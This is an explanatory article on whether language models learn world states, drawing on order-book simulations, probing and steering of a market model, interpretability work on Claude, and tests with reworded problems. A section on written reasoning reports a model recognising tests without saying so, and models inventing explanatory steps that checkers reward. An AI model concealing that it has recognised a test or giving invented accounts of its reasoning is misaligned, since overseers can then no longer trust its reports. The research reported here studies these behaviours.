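Doubling the data divides the error by about 2.2, while doubling the number of bins multiplies it by about 2.5. Using fewer bins therefore reduces the error, but it makes the predicted positions coarser.

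The alternative is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that numbers did worse because small errors accumulate as the model predicts from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. When they added random noise to the past positions during training, the model learned to correct for such errors, and numbers then gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

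Because it had 100 past positions to use, even this model learned ellipses, as Kepler did, instead of working with forces. Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the forces.

Newton's laws need much less of the past. For a short time step Δt and a star of mass M, the next position is approximately

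rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ − (Δt)² GM rᵢ / |rᵢ|³

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last is the pull of the star. The current and previous positions are therefore enough to calculate the next one. When Liu and colleagues limited the model to these two positions, the R² for the forces rose to about 0.999, and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

The Keplerian model, which could average over 100 noisy positions, predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately than the model that computed forces. A developer who chose between them by forecasting error would therefore pick the Keplerian model, even though it had not learned Newton's law.

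Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can learn forces from positions, so the design does not make this impossible. However, their world is easier because the star's pull has the same strength throughout their orbit data, while Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. Liu and colleagues also read the forces from the model's activations, which does not establish that the model would apply Newton's law to a new task. And they chose two positions because they already knew the form of the law. The developer of a market model does not have that knowledge outside a simulation, so nobody can tell them how many past orders are enough.

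### An order book with 756 states

Chen and Glasserman (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, built such a simulation. Their basic order book has three prices, at most five shares waiting at each, and orders of one or two shares. It is small enough to count every state. If k of the three prices have shares waiting, there are C(3, k) ways to choose those prices, k + 1 ways to divide them between sellers above and buyers below, and 5ᵏ combinations of volumes. The total is

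1 + 30 + 225 + 500 = 756

By the same count, a book with ten prices and up to 100 shares at each would have more than 10²¹ states.

The events are limit orders, market orders and cancellations, which change the order book by the usual matching rule. In each state of the book, every legal event is equally likely to come next. The current book therefore contains everything relevant to a forecast, regardless of how it reached that state, a condition known as the Markov property.

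Each training sequence begins with a code for the starting book and a code for a goal book, followed by the events that lead from one to the other. Chen and Glasserman trained three transformers of about 86.4 million parameters. One learned from 500,000 shortest routes between books, and the other two from 10 million random histories each, averaging about 20 events for one and 50 for the other. They report qualitatively very similar results with a network of about 1.5 billion parameters.

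They compared the networks with a frequency table, which records how often each event followed each state in the longer random histories and uses these frequencies as its forecast. The table is given the current state, whereas a transformer has to infer it from the starting book and the events. The comparison is therefore unequal, but it shows whether the training data contain enough information to forecast correctly when the state is known.

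The first test was to reach a goal book from a starting book using only legal events. The transformers succeeded in 95.5% to 99.4% of cases, and the table in 0.7%, because it has no mechanism for choosing events that lead to a goal. The transformers also did more than copy their training sequences. Only 10.4% of the shorter random histories took the shortest route to the goal, but the model trained on them took it in 90.6% of its attempts.

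The compression test went less well. For each book, Chen and Glasserman generated two different histories that end in it. They had the model produce 30 continuations of the first history, then checked whether it gave every event in those continuations a probability above 1% when they followed the second history instead. A book passes only if all 30 continuations do. The transformers scored between 42.0% and 61.1%, while the frequency table scored 99.9%.

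A model can score 42% while losing track of the book much less than 58% of the time, because all 30 continuations must pass. If each had a 98% chance of passing, independently of the rest, all 30 would pass only about 55% of the time. Chen and Glasserman also report in a footnote that the two random-history models did well on the distinction and detour tests, and that these models' activations contain information about the true state. Their conclusion that the networks fail to learn the state of the book is therefore too strong if it means that the state is missing from the networks. Beckmann and colleagues similarly found a map inside a taxi model that had failed the same kind of test. But a trader who uses a model for forecasts needs its probabilities to be right, and Chen and Glasserman measured those probabilities directly.

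### Forecasts that depend on irrelevant history

They measured the error in a forecast by total variation distance. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same events a, it is

TV = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The distance is 0 when the forecasts are identical and 1 when they have no possible event in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two forecasts give to any group of events. If the distance is 0.2, the forecasts differ by 20 percentage points on the probability of some group of events, perhaps "a cancellation or a market order".

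In one of their examples, two shares are on offer at each of the three prices and nobody is bidding. Twenty events are possible, so each has a true probability of 5%. These are the five that the model rated most likely, after a particular history of five events:

| Next event | True probability | Model's probability | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel 2 shares at the highest price | 5.0% | 24.5% | 19.5 points |
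| Cancel 1 share at the highest price | 5.0% | 24.1% | 19.1 points |
| Offer 2 shares at the middle price | 5.0% | 19.0% | 14.0 points |
| Offer 1 share at the highest price | 5.0% | 13.2% | 8.2 points |
| Offer 2 shares at the highest price | 5.0% | 10.6% | 5.6 points |

The model gives a cancellation at the highest price a probability of about 49% instead of the true 10%. It overestimates the probabilities of this and four other events by a total of 66.4 percentage points. It gives the remaining 15 events a combined probability of 8.6% instead of 75%, a shortfall of the same size. Half the sum of the excesses and shortfalls is about 0.66, in line with the distance of 0.665 that Chen and Glasserman report. All five overestimated events are legal, so a test of legality would not detect these errors.

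Most forecasts were much better than this one. The table below gives the forecasts' average distance from the true probabilities, for the next event and for the next three events taken as a sequence.

| Predictor | Valid sequences | Compression score | Distance, next event | Distance, next three events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99.4% | 61.1% | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Trained on shorter random histories | 98.5% | 42.0% | 0.11 | 0.28 |
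| Trained on longer random histories | 95.5% | 48.0% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Frequency table | 0.7% | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The model trained on shortest routes has the best compression score of the three transformers but by far the worst forecasts. A shortest route contains only events that bring the goal closer, so its events do not occur with the book's true frequencies, and even a model that learned them accurately would forecast badly. The random histories do follow the true frequencies, so the other two models' errors are stronger evidence of flaws in what they learned. These errors are modest for the next event but grow as the forecast extends further.

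Chen and Glasserman also measured how much a forecast changes with the history when the current book stays the same. In one pair of histories, the book ends with five shares on offer at the highest price, no orders at the middle price and bids for two shares at the lowest. The rules then allow 18 equally likely events, so each has a true probability of about 5.6%. The model's probability for an order to buy two shares at the middle price was 27.8% after one history and 0.2% after the other.

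They call this spurious predictability, meaning that the model finds a pattern in past events that seems to help forecast the next one, when no such pattern exists. To see whether the errors were systematic, they compared the model's forecast with the true expected share of coming events that would be buy orders, cancellations, market orders or large orders, subtracting the true share from the forecast. They then tried to explain this error by regression, a method that estimates how much each of several features contributes to an outcome. Four features described the current book, and six described the history, including its length and the fraction of past events that were buy orders. They ran twelve regressions, one for each of the four kinds of event in forecasts over one, two and three events.

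If the model worked only from the current book, the history features would explain nothing. For the model trained on shorter histories, at least one of them was statistically significant in eight of the twelve regressions. Some of this could be chance. With six features and the usual 5% threshold, each regression has about a 26% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent, so about three of the twelve would be expected to have one. Eight is well above that, though the regressions overlap and so are not separate pieces of evidence. Chen and Glasserman report that many of the features remain significant under a stricter threshold that corrects for multiple tests.

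The model's errors resemble patterns that traders would recognise. After a history with many buy orders, it predicted too few new ones, as if buying tended to reverse. After events that reduced the number of waiting shares, it shifted its forecasts from buy orders towards cancellations, as if traders were withdrawing from the market. A trader could easily explain either pattern but would gain nothing by acting on it, because the simulation contains neither effect.

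The transformers did worse on larger order books. Chen and Glasserman repeated the experiment with 8,281 states, by allowing more shares at each price, and with 41,553 states, by using eight prices. The transformers still produced valid sequences in at least 94.1% of cases, but the compression scores of the random-history models fell to between 23% and 34%, and their forecasts moved further from the true probabilities. The frequency table remained nearly perfect. But the number of states grew about 11-fold and 55-fold while the training data only doubled and tripled, so the transformers had far fewer examples of each state. More data per state might recover some of the loss. A real order book has so many states that nobody could collect examples of more than a tiny fraction of them.

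### From event codes to language models

The networks that Chen and Glasserman call large language models have never processed text. A commercial language model has far more parameters, and its training text includes explanations of how order books work. It can also write out the state of the order book after each event before it answers, which the small networks could not do. Applying the order-book results to a commercial model is therefore an inference, and it could be wrong in either direction. The larger model might track the book better because it can work step by step, or worse because its training text includes a great deal of market commentary in which past buying is treated as predictive.

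Both studies led by Vafa included small tests of models trained on text. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. When two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 for compression. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although masses are constant within one solar system, so anyone who recognises gravity can take one known value and scale it by the inverse square of the distance.

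These models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so their difficulty was recognising where it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced the three it used. Neither experiment is good evidence of how often a current model would fail.

The order-book simulation also leaves out much of what makes real markets hard to forecast. Its events arrive at random, and traders don't react to each other or try to mislead each other. It tests whether a network can follow the matching rule and recognise that nothing else matters. In a real market, recent trades can reveal hidden orders, and one order often leads to others, so a forecaster who ignores the history may lose useful information. If a language model's forecast changes with the history while the visible book stays the same, the model may have found a real pattern or invented one. Outside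 a simulation, there are no known true probabilities to check the forecast against.

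## What is found inside the models

Researchers can also record everything a model computes while it makes a prediction. At each token, the model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the rest of its calculation uses. If the model keeps track of an order book, its activations should encode the state of that book.

### Probing and steering

To find it, researchers use a probe, a simple predictor that reads one quantity from the activations. They run the model on many order histories and store the activations h from each, together with the true value y of the quantity, such as the best ask. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

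ŷ = w · h + b

comes as close as possible to y, and they score the probe on histories that they left out of the fitting. An R² of 1 means that the probe is always right, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average every time.

The best-known early example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw a board, yet the researchers could use probes to read the positions of the pieces from its activations. Other researchers later found that a linear probe is enough if it is trained with the right labels for the squares, and similar results exist for chess and for models trained on computer programs.

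A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a clear case in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" could be read from the activations whatever task followed, and the researchers replaced it there with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model then answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The model therefore used the readable word to answer some questions but not to do these other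 tasks. The test covered only eight passages, but the pattern was nearly the same in all of them.

Changing the activations in this way is called steering. In its simplest form, the researcher adds a multiple of some direction v,

h′ = h + αv

and checks whether the output changes as the meaning of v implies. If v stands for heavy buying, a positive α should make the model expect more buy orders, and a negative α fewer.

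### A model trained on real order messages

*Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues, 2026) follows the Othello-GPT study and applies both methods to a real market. Its model has 8.2 million parameters and learned from four years of messages about eight large US stocks, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. Each message reports a new order, a cancellation or a trade. The model never receives the order book, so anything it contains about the book or the flow of orders must come from the messages.

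The model uses a state-space architecture, not a transformer. It carries a fixed-size block of numbers from one token to the next and must store anything it needs from earlier tokens in that block, because it can't go back to them. Mohl and colleagues found most of the information about the market in that block.

The main quantity they looked for was order-flow imbalance, the net pressure to buy over the last W messages:

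OFI(W) = Σ (eᵇ − eᵃ)

Here eᵇ and eᵃ are the changes each message makes at the best bid and the best ask. If the best price stays the same, e is the change in the number of shares waiting there. If the price improves (a higher bid or a lower ask), e is the whole new queue. If it worsens, e is minus the whole old queue. In the starting book from the first section, a market order to buy 60 shares reduces the queue at the best ask by 60, so it adds 60 to the imbalance. A limit order to buy 50 shares at $10.01 adds 50. Cancelling all 150 shares at $10.00 subtracts 150.

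The researchers tested the model on 2,014 stretches of 500 messages about Google's shares from January 2026, which was not in its training data. They compared it with a predictor given a snapshot of the book and with a model of the same design with random weights. They included the random model because even an untrained network can retain traces of its recent input.

| Quantity | R², trained model | R², random-weights twin | R², book snapshot |
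|---|---|---|---|
| Order-flow imbalance, last 500 messages | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Order-flow imbalance, last 10 messages | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Traded volume | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Volatility of the price | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Shares waiting at the ten best prices on each side | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

The model does worse than the snapshot only in the last row, where the snapshot is about 500 messages old. Most waiting orders stay in place for a long time, and a model that starts with 500 messages has information only about the parts of the book those messages touched.

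Each layer's state contains 65,536 numbers, far more than the 2,014 examples, so a probe could have fitted noise. To guard against this, Mohl and colleagues penalised large weights and scored the probe on held-out days. When they fitted it only on earlier days and tested it on later ones, the R² for order-flow imbalance was still 0.53. They also traced how much each message contributed to the probe's reading. The latest 56 messages supplied half of it, while in the random twin a single message supplied 51%. Training had therefore given the model a longer memory than its design provides alone.

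The probe could also read order-flow imbalance for JPMorgan and Oracle, two stocks that the model had never seen. On eight of the ten stocks, the R² was between 0.26 and 0.60. It was near zero for Meta and Microsoft, although the model had trained on both. In those two stocks, a few extreme bursts of orders account for much of the variation, and the probe misses them. When the researchers capped the extreme values or used ranks instead, every stock scored at least 0.4. This supports the claim that the model tracks order flow in general, but traders have most to lose in the extreme bursts, which the probe could not read.

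To steer the model, the researchers took its average state after the third of stretches with the most buying pressure and subtracted its average state after the third with the least. Adding different amounts of this difference moved the probability that the next order would be a buy from 0.42 to 0.61. Thirty directions built the same way from shuffled labels did not have this effect, so it wasn't just a result of disturbing the network. The direction for traded volume raised the probability that the next message would be a trade from 0.002 to 0.090.

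They then let the steered model generate 50 messages and ran these through a matching engine. A strong push towards high volume raised the median number of shares traded from 25 to 187. A push towards selling produced more selling, but the price stayed within the range that the shuffled directions gave. This is a weakness in the results, because imbalance is supposed to matter by moving prices. Random variation over so few messages may have hidden an effect, or the model may not have learned how order flow moves prices.

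The model's state also contained little information about where the price would go. A probe for the change in the mid-price over the next 25 messages had an R² of about 0.04, compared with 0.036 for the visible book. When the price moved, the probe predicted the direction correctly 61.2% of the time and the book snapshot 61.8%, but nobody knows beforehand which stretches will contain a move. The state helped slightly in predicting future order flow, explaining up to 5% of the variation, while the book explained almost none. These results are what one would expect in a nearly efficient market.

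### How a model can contain the state and still forecast badly

Mohl and colleagues conclude that their model has learned the market's flow. Chen and Glasserman conclude that their transformers had not learned the state of the simulated book, because irrelevant history changed the forecasts. Yet the two transformers trained on random histories did well on a probe test. These two results are compatible because a probe can ignore everything in the activations except the quantity it is trained to predict, while the model's forecast may depend on all the activations.

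Suppose a network stores two numbers: s, which describes the current order book, and z, the share of past orders that were buys. A probe can read s perfectly by giving z no weight. But if the network's own score for "the next order is a buy" is s − 0.2z, its forecast will still fall after a run of buying. In the simulation this is an error, similar to one that Chen and Glasserman found. Steering would not reveal it either, because changing s changes the forecast in the right direction. The error appears only when someone changes the history while keeping the book the same, as Chen and Glasserman did.

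The same test on Apple's shares would be inconclusive, because in a real market the history can be informative. Order-flow imbalance summarizes that history, so a forecast that depends on it may be right. Mohl and colleagues established that the model's expectations move in the right direction. It is unknown whether the correct probability of a buy order was 0.61 or, say, 0.55.

The random-history models' errors were small. On average, different histories changed their forecasts of the next event by a total variation distance of 0.06 or 0.07, so the models could still hold an accurate record of the book. Mohl and colleagues' model has a different design and may not make the same mistakes, but its probe scores do not rule them out.

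### Partial rules and intermediate steps in text-trained models

Researchers can compute the quantities that an order-book model ought to track because the model has only one task. There is no comparable set of quantities for a commercial language model, so researchers usually take one narrow skill or a single answer and trace how the model arrives at it.

Arithmetic is a good place to start because everyone agrees on the rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components affect the answer, they ran the model on a second problem, copied one component's activation from that run into the first, and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce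 most of the correct answers.

Each of these neurons responds to some pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit it, rather than carrying out the subtraction that children learn at school. One neuron in Llama 3, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Together, such rules can pick out an answer that none could alone. If one rule favours numbers between 150 and 180, another numbers ending in 8, and a third numbers below 165, only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

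They tested it by switching off all the neurons that follow one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points out of 95 on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, it had relevant rules, but together they gave the correct answer too little support. This explains how a model can be right on most sums and wrong on one that looks no harder.

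The study has two important limits. Its models treated a number such as 226 as one token, and a model that reads each digit separately might learn something closer to the school method. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas current ones can write out the steps or use a calculator.

Models also combine several routes when they answer verbal questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced individual answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million "features", which are units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influence one another and tested the graph by changing those features in the original model.

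One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had worked out the state on the way to the answer, but the graph also contained a shortcut alongside these two steps. For a patient with symptoms of heart trouble, the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell whether it had compared how likely chest pain was under the competing diagnoses.

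Recognising a name can be enough to make a model answer, even when it lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model that Lindsey and colleagues studied named a famous one he did not write. It activates "can't answer" features by default, but features for familiar names, such as Karpathy's, suppress them. A question about the accounts of a well-known company might cause the same mistake, though the study did not test this.

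They picked their examples from the cases that worked, and say that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The newer study by Gurnee and colleagues tests more cases. Its "Jacobian lens" finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens found "spider" in its activations, although the word appeared nowhere in the text. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

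Only a small part of what can be read from a model seems to affect its answers. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built an ordinary probe for the hidden concept and split it in two. The part that matched the lens's word directions accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they blocked it from acting through the word directions. A probe could therefore score well by reading numbers that hardly affect the answer.

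The lens also shows steps in arithmetic. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successively later layers. This fits with the findings of Nikankin and colleagues, because a model can work through a problem in the right order and still rely on partial rules for each addition or multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one feature acts like an entry in an addition table for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed an answer from 1995 to 1998.

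Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model processes small numbers in some other way, or the lens reads them from the wrong place. This gap is inconvenient for financial questions, where most of the facts are numbers.

### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz organise such findings into three tiers. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, and each tier adds a wider kind of connection:

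- Conceptual understanding: the model has one internal feature for the many ways in which a thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures.
- State-of-the-world understanding: the model connects features into facts and keeps track as they change.
- Principled understanding: the model replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that produces them.

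For an order book, the three tiers of understanding would be a concept of the best ask, a record that 100 shares are now on offer at $10.02, and the matching rule. Evidence for the third tier includes "grokking", in which a small network appears to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly begins to solve new ones, usually while becoming simpler inside. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models still use rules of thumb alongside the higher tiers, so they ask which mechanism handles a given task rather than which tier language models as a whole belong to.

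They also discuss the objection that any system that compresses data well will contain quantities that correlate with whatever produced the data. A number that rises whenever a text mentions the bridge therefore need not be about the bridge. They reply that a representation must also play a causal role in what the model does, and they point to steering. When researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

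This reply is only partly convincing. A model that had learned only how people write about the bridge would also need an internal feature that turns the conversation towards bridges, and forcing that feature to an extreme would have much the same effect. The swap from spider to ant is better evidence because it correctly changed the answer to a further question. A comparable test for a market would use the order for 100 shares, which raises the best ask when 100 shares are on offer at $10.02 but not when 500 are. If a researcher changed only the model's internal record of the shares on offer from 100 to 500, and its answer switched from "rises" to "unchanged", that would be strong evidence that the model was working from the state of the book. Even then, the model might use a rule of thumb if the next question were worded differently.

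### Why written reasoning is not a record of the computation

Lindsey and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and the explanation it gives afterwards, often misrepresent what happens inside the model, although this text is much easier to read than the model's internals.

A model can compute something without writing any of it down. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. As it copied the sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its activations. In tests of the model's behaviour, they also found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in its activations, a sign that it had recognised the situation as a test. Its replies did not always mention this. Removing these words from the activations could make the model behave badly in ways it had not before.

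The text can also contain steps that did not lead to the answer. A reader commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about its 2025 research, described a mathematics example in which Claude settled on the result first and then found steps that would arrive at it. Training does little to prevent this. If a checker looks only at the final total, a correct total earns full reward even when the explanation is invented.

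The steps a model writes out can help produce its answer even if they leave out much of the process. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except for words that the model was about to say. With the strongest version of this treatment, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the removal did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to carry internally.

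Suppose a model forecasts that a share will rise and explains that buyers want more shares than sellers are offering. A trader can test the explanation by swapping the sizes of the buy and sell queues and asking again. If the forecast stays the same, the queues did not determine it. If it changes, they had some influence, though other things may have had more. The trader can also judge the explanation as an argument, since a sound argument is useful however it was produced. But someone tracing the cause of a wrong forecast cannot rely on the model's explanation, and will do better with a stored record of each step's inputs and outputs.

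## Reworded problems and new problems

Without looking inside a model, researchers can test whether it relies on familiar wording. They change the names, numbers or conventions in a problem that models answer well, keep its structure the same, and measure how much accuracy falls. They can also set problems whose solutions were not in the training text, so that no model can answer by recalling the solution.

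### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar conventions

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four language models 11 tasks, under the usual conventions and under changed ones. In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base ten and 63 in base nine, but the method of adding each column and carrying is the same. These are some of the results for GPT-4, with an instruction to think step by step:

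| Task | Usual convention | Changed convention |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98.2% (base ten) | 38.6% (base nine) |
| Predicting what a Python program returns | 73.5% (lists count from 0) | 24.8% (lists count from 1) |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | 98.8% (premises mostly fit common sense) | 82.7% (premises violate it) |
| Giving the coordinates of three objects | 98% (normal compass) | 9% (compass turned by 180 degrees) |

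GPT-4 usually understood the new convention. In base nine, it correctly named the number after a given one 90% of the time. It always gave the rotated compass directions correctly, but it placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of cases.

Accuracy was higher for more common conventions. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base eight and 74.0% in base sixteen, which programmers use. It scored only 38.6% in base nine and 56.5% in base eleven, although nine and eleven are closer to ten. *Embers of Autoregression* found the same pattern with common and rare ciphers.

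But GPT-4's score of 38.6% in base nine required some ability to add in that base, not just recitation, since a random guess at the sum of two-digit numbers is right about once in a hundred times. Sixteen worked examples raised its accuracy in base nine to 88.4%. In base eight, a single example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%, so GPT-4 could evidently add in base eight but did not do so reliably until it had seen an example.

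Sensitivity to wording and inability to reason are therefore different faults, and this design measures them separately. The drop in accuracy indicates how much a model depends on familiar conditions, and the remaining accuracy indicates what it can do without them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite. They expect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar conventions if rushed, but not if given enough time.

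### Irrelevant details in school arithmetic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues applied the same idea to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

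| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The evidence that new names and numbers alone cause failures is weak for the stronger models. GPT-4o's score fell by a tenth of a point. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was more than one standard deviation above the average for the new versions, possibly because the originals had leaked into the training data. Critics replied that the original score comes from only 100 questions, so it is also subject to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences are not statistically significant under the test these critics prefer.

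They also treat the variation in scores between sets of 100 questions as a sign of fragile reasoning. But if GPT-4o made random slips on 5.1% of questions, the standard deviation of its scores would be about 2.2 points. The observed figure was 1.9. So the variation only shows that the model sometimes slips, which was already clear from its average score.

The irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another question, Liam buys school supplies for $291 at today's prices, and prices were 10% lower last year. Asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

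Writers seldom include a detail for no reason, so a reader might assume that the five small kiwis are supposed to matter. That does not excuse the mistake about Liam's shopping, because the question asks what he should pay now. Company reports contain many true statements that are irrelevant to a particular question, so being misled by irrelevant details matters more in finance than trouble with new names would.

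These models date from 2024, so their results are no guide to how often a 2026 model makes the same mistake. Even within the study, the newer training helped. Adding two conditions lowered GPT-4o's score by seven points and o1-preview's by only two, and the irrelevant clause led o1-preview to a wrong answer less often.

### A famous puzzle with new names

The puzzle known as Cheryl's Birthday spread across the internet in 2015. Cheryl lists ten possible dates for her birthday: May 15, 16 and 19, June 17 and 18, July 14 and 16, and August 14, 15 and 17. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. They then have a short conversation:

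1. Albert says that he doesn't know the birthday, but is sure that Bernard doesn't either. The days 18 and 19 appear only once in the list, so Bernard would know the answer if he had heard either of them. Albert can exclude this only if the month is not May or June.
2. Bernard says that he now knows. If the day were 14, he could not choose between July and August, so it is not 14.
3. Albert says that he now knows too. If the month were August, he could not choose between 15 and 17, so the birthday is July 16.

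In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024) gave GPT-4 the original puzzle three times, and it answered correctly with a clear explanation each time. They then changed the names and replaced the months with October, January, April and December. GPT-4 gave the wrong date twice, and the third time it gave the right date without valid reasoning. In both wrong answers, it mentioned May and June, which were not in the new puzzle. This is unusually direct evidence that the model was drawing on the text of the original.

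The test also consisted of only six runs on one puzzle. In Perez-Cruz and Shin's online annex, Cheryl, Albert and Bernard become Jonnie, John and Jon. These names are easy to confuse, so the new version may have been harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Perez-Cruz and Shin predicted that later models would solve it because they expected their analysis to enter the training text. A correct answer from a current model would therefore prove little.

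*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a newer test built on familiar puzzles, covers many more cases. Three people marked the models' answers to 149 puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o. These percentages do not separate the effect of a familiar text from the difficulty of the puzzles, but they suggest that training models to reason step by step helped. The improvement was uneven. While o3 failed only three of the puzzles that GPT-4o solved, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 25 of the 69 that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved.

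Liu and Ding (December 2025) changed the task rather than rewording it. They tested Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained further on records of psychology experiments to predict people's choices. When they replaced an experiment's instructions with different ones, Centaur kept giving the answers from the original experiment, apparently because it had learned to recognise the experiment from the remaining text. Centaur's specialised training may have encouraged this, so the result is weaker evidence about general models. But it is a good reason to distrust high scores for a model trained on one kind of record, such as psychology experiments or trades.

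Researchers have documented many other faults, mostly one at a time. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) surveys these studies without trying to settle whether models reason as people do. The earlier works on failures listed in its introduction date from 2021 to 2024, so they mostly concern models that developers have since replaced. A survey like this is a useful list of faults to test for in a new model, but it can't establish which of them the model still has.

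### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made problems longer instead of rewording them. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write long chains of thought, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The same short procedure works for any number of disks.

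Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning. They did no better when the prompt included the procedure for solving the puzzle, so finding a method was not the main difficulty.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault, and made three main objections:

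- Output limits: at about ten tokens per move, a model that can write 64,000 tokens has room for the solution with 12 disks but not with many more. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they did so to keep the answer short.
- Impossible puzzles: in River Crossing, another of the four, the researchers had included cases that have no solution and counted them as failures.
- The form of the answer: when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials.

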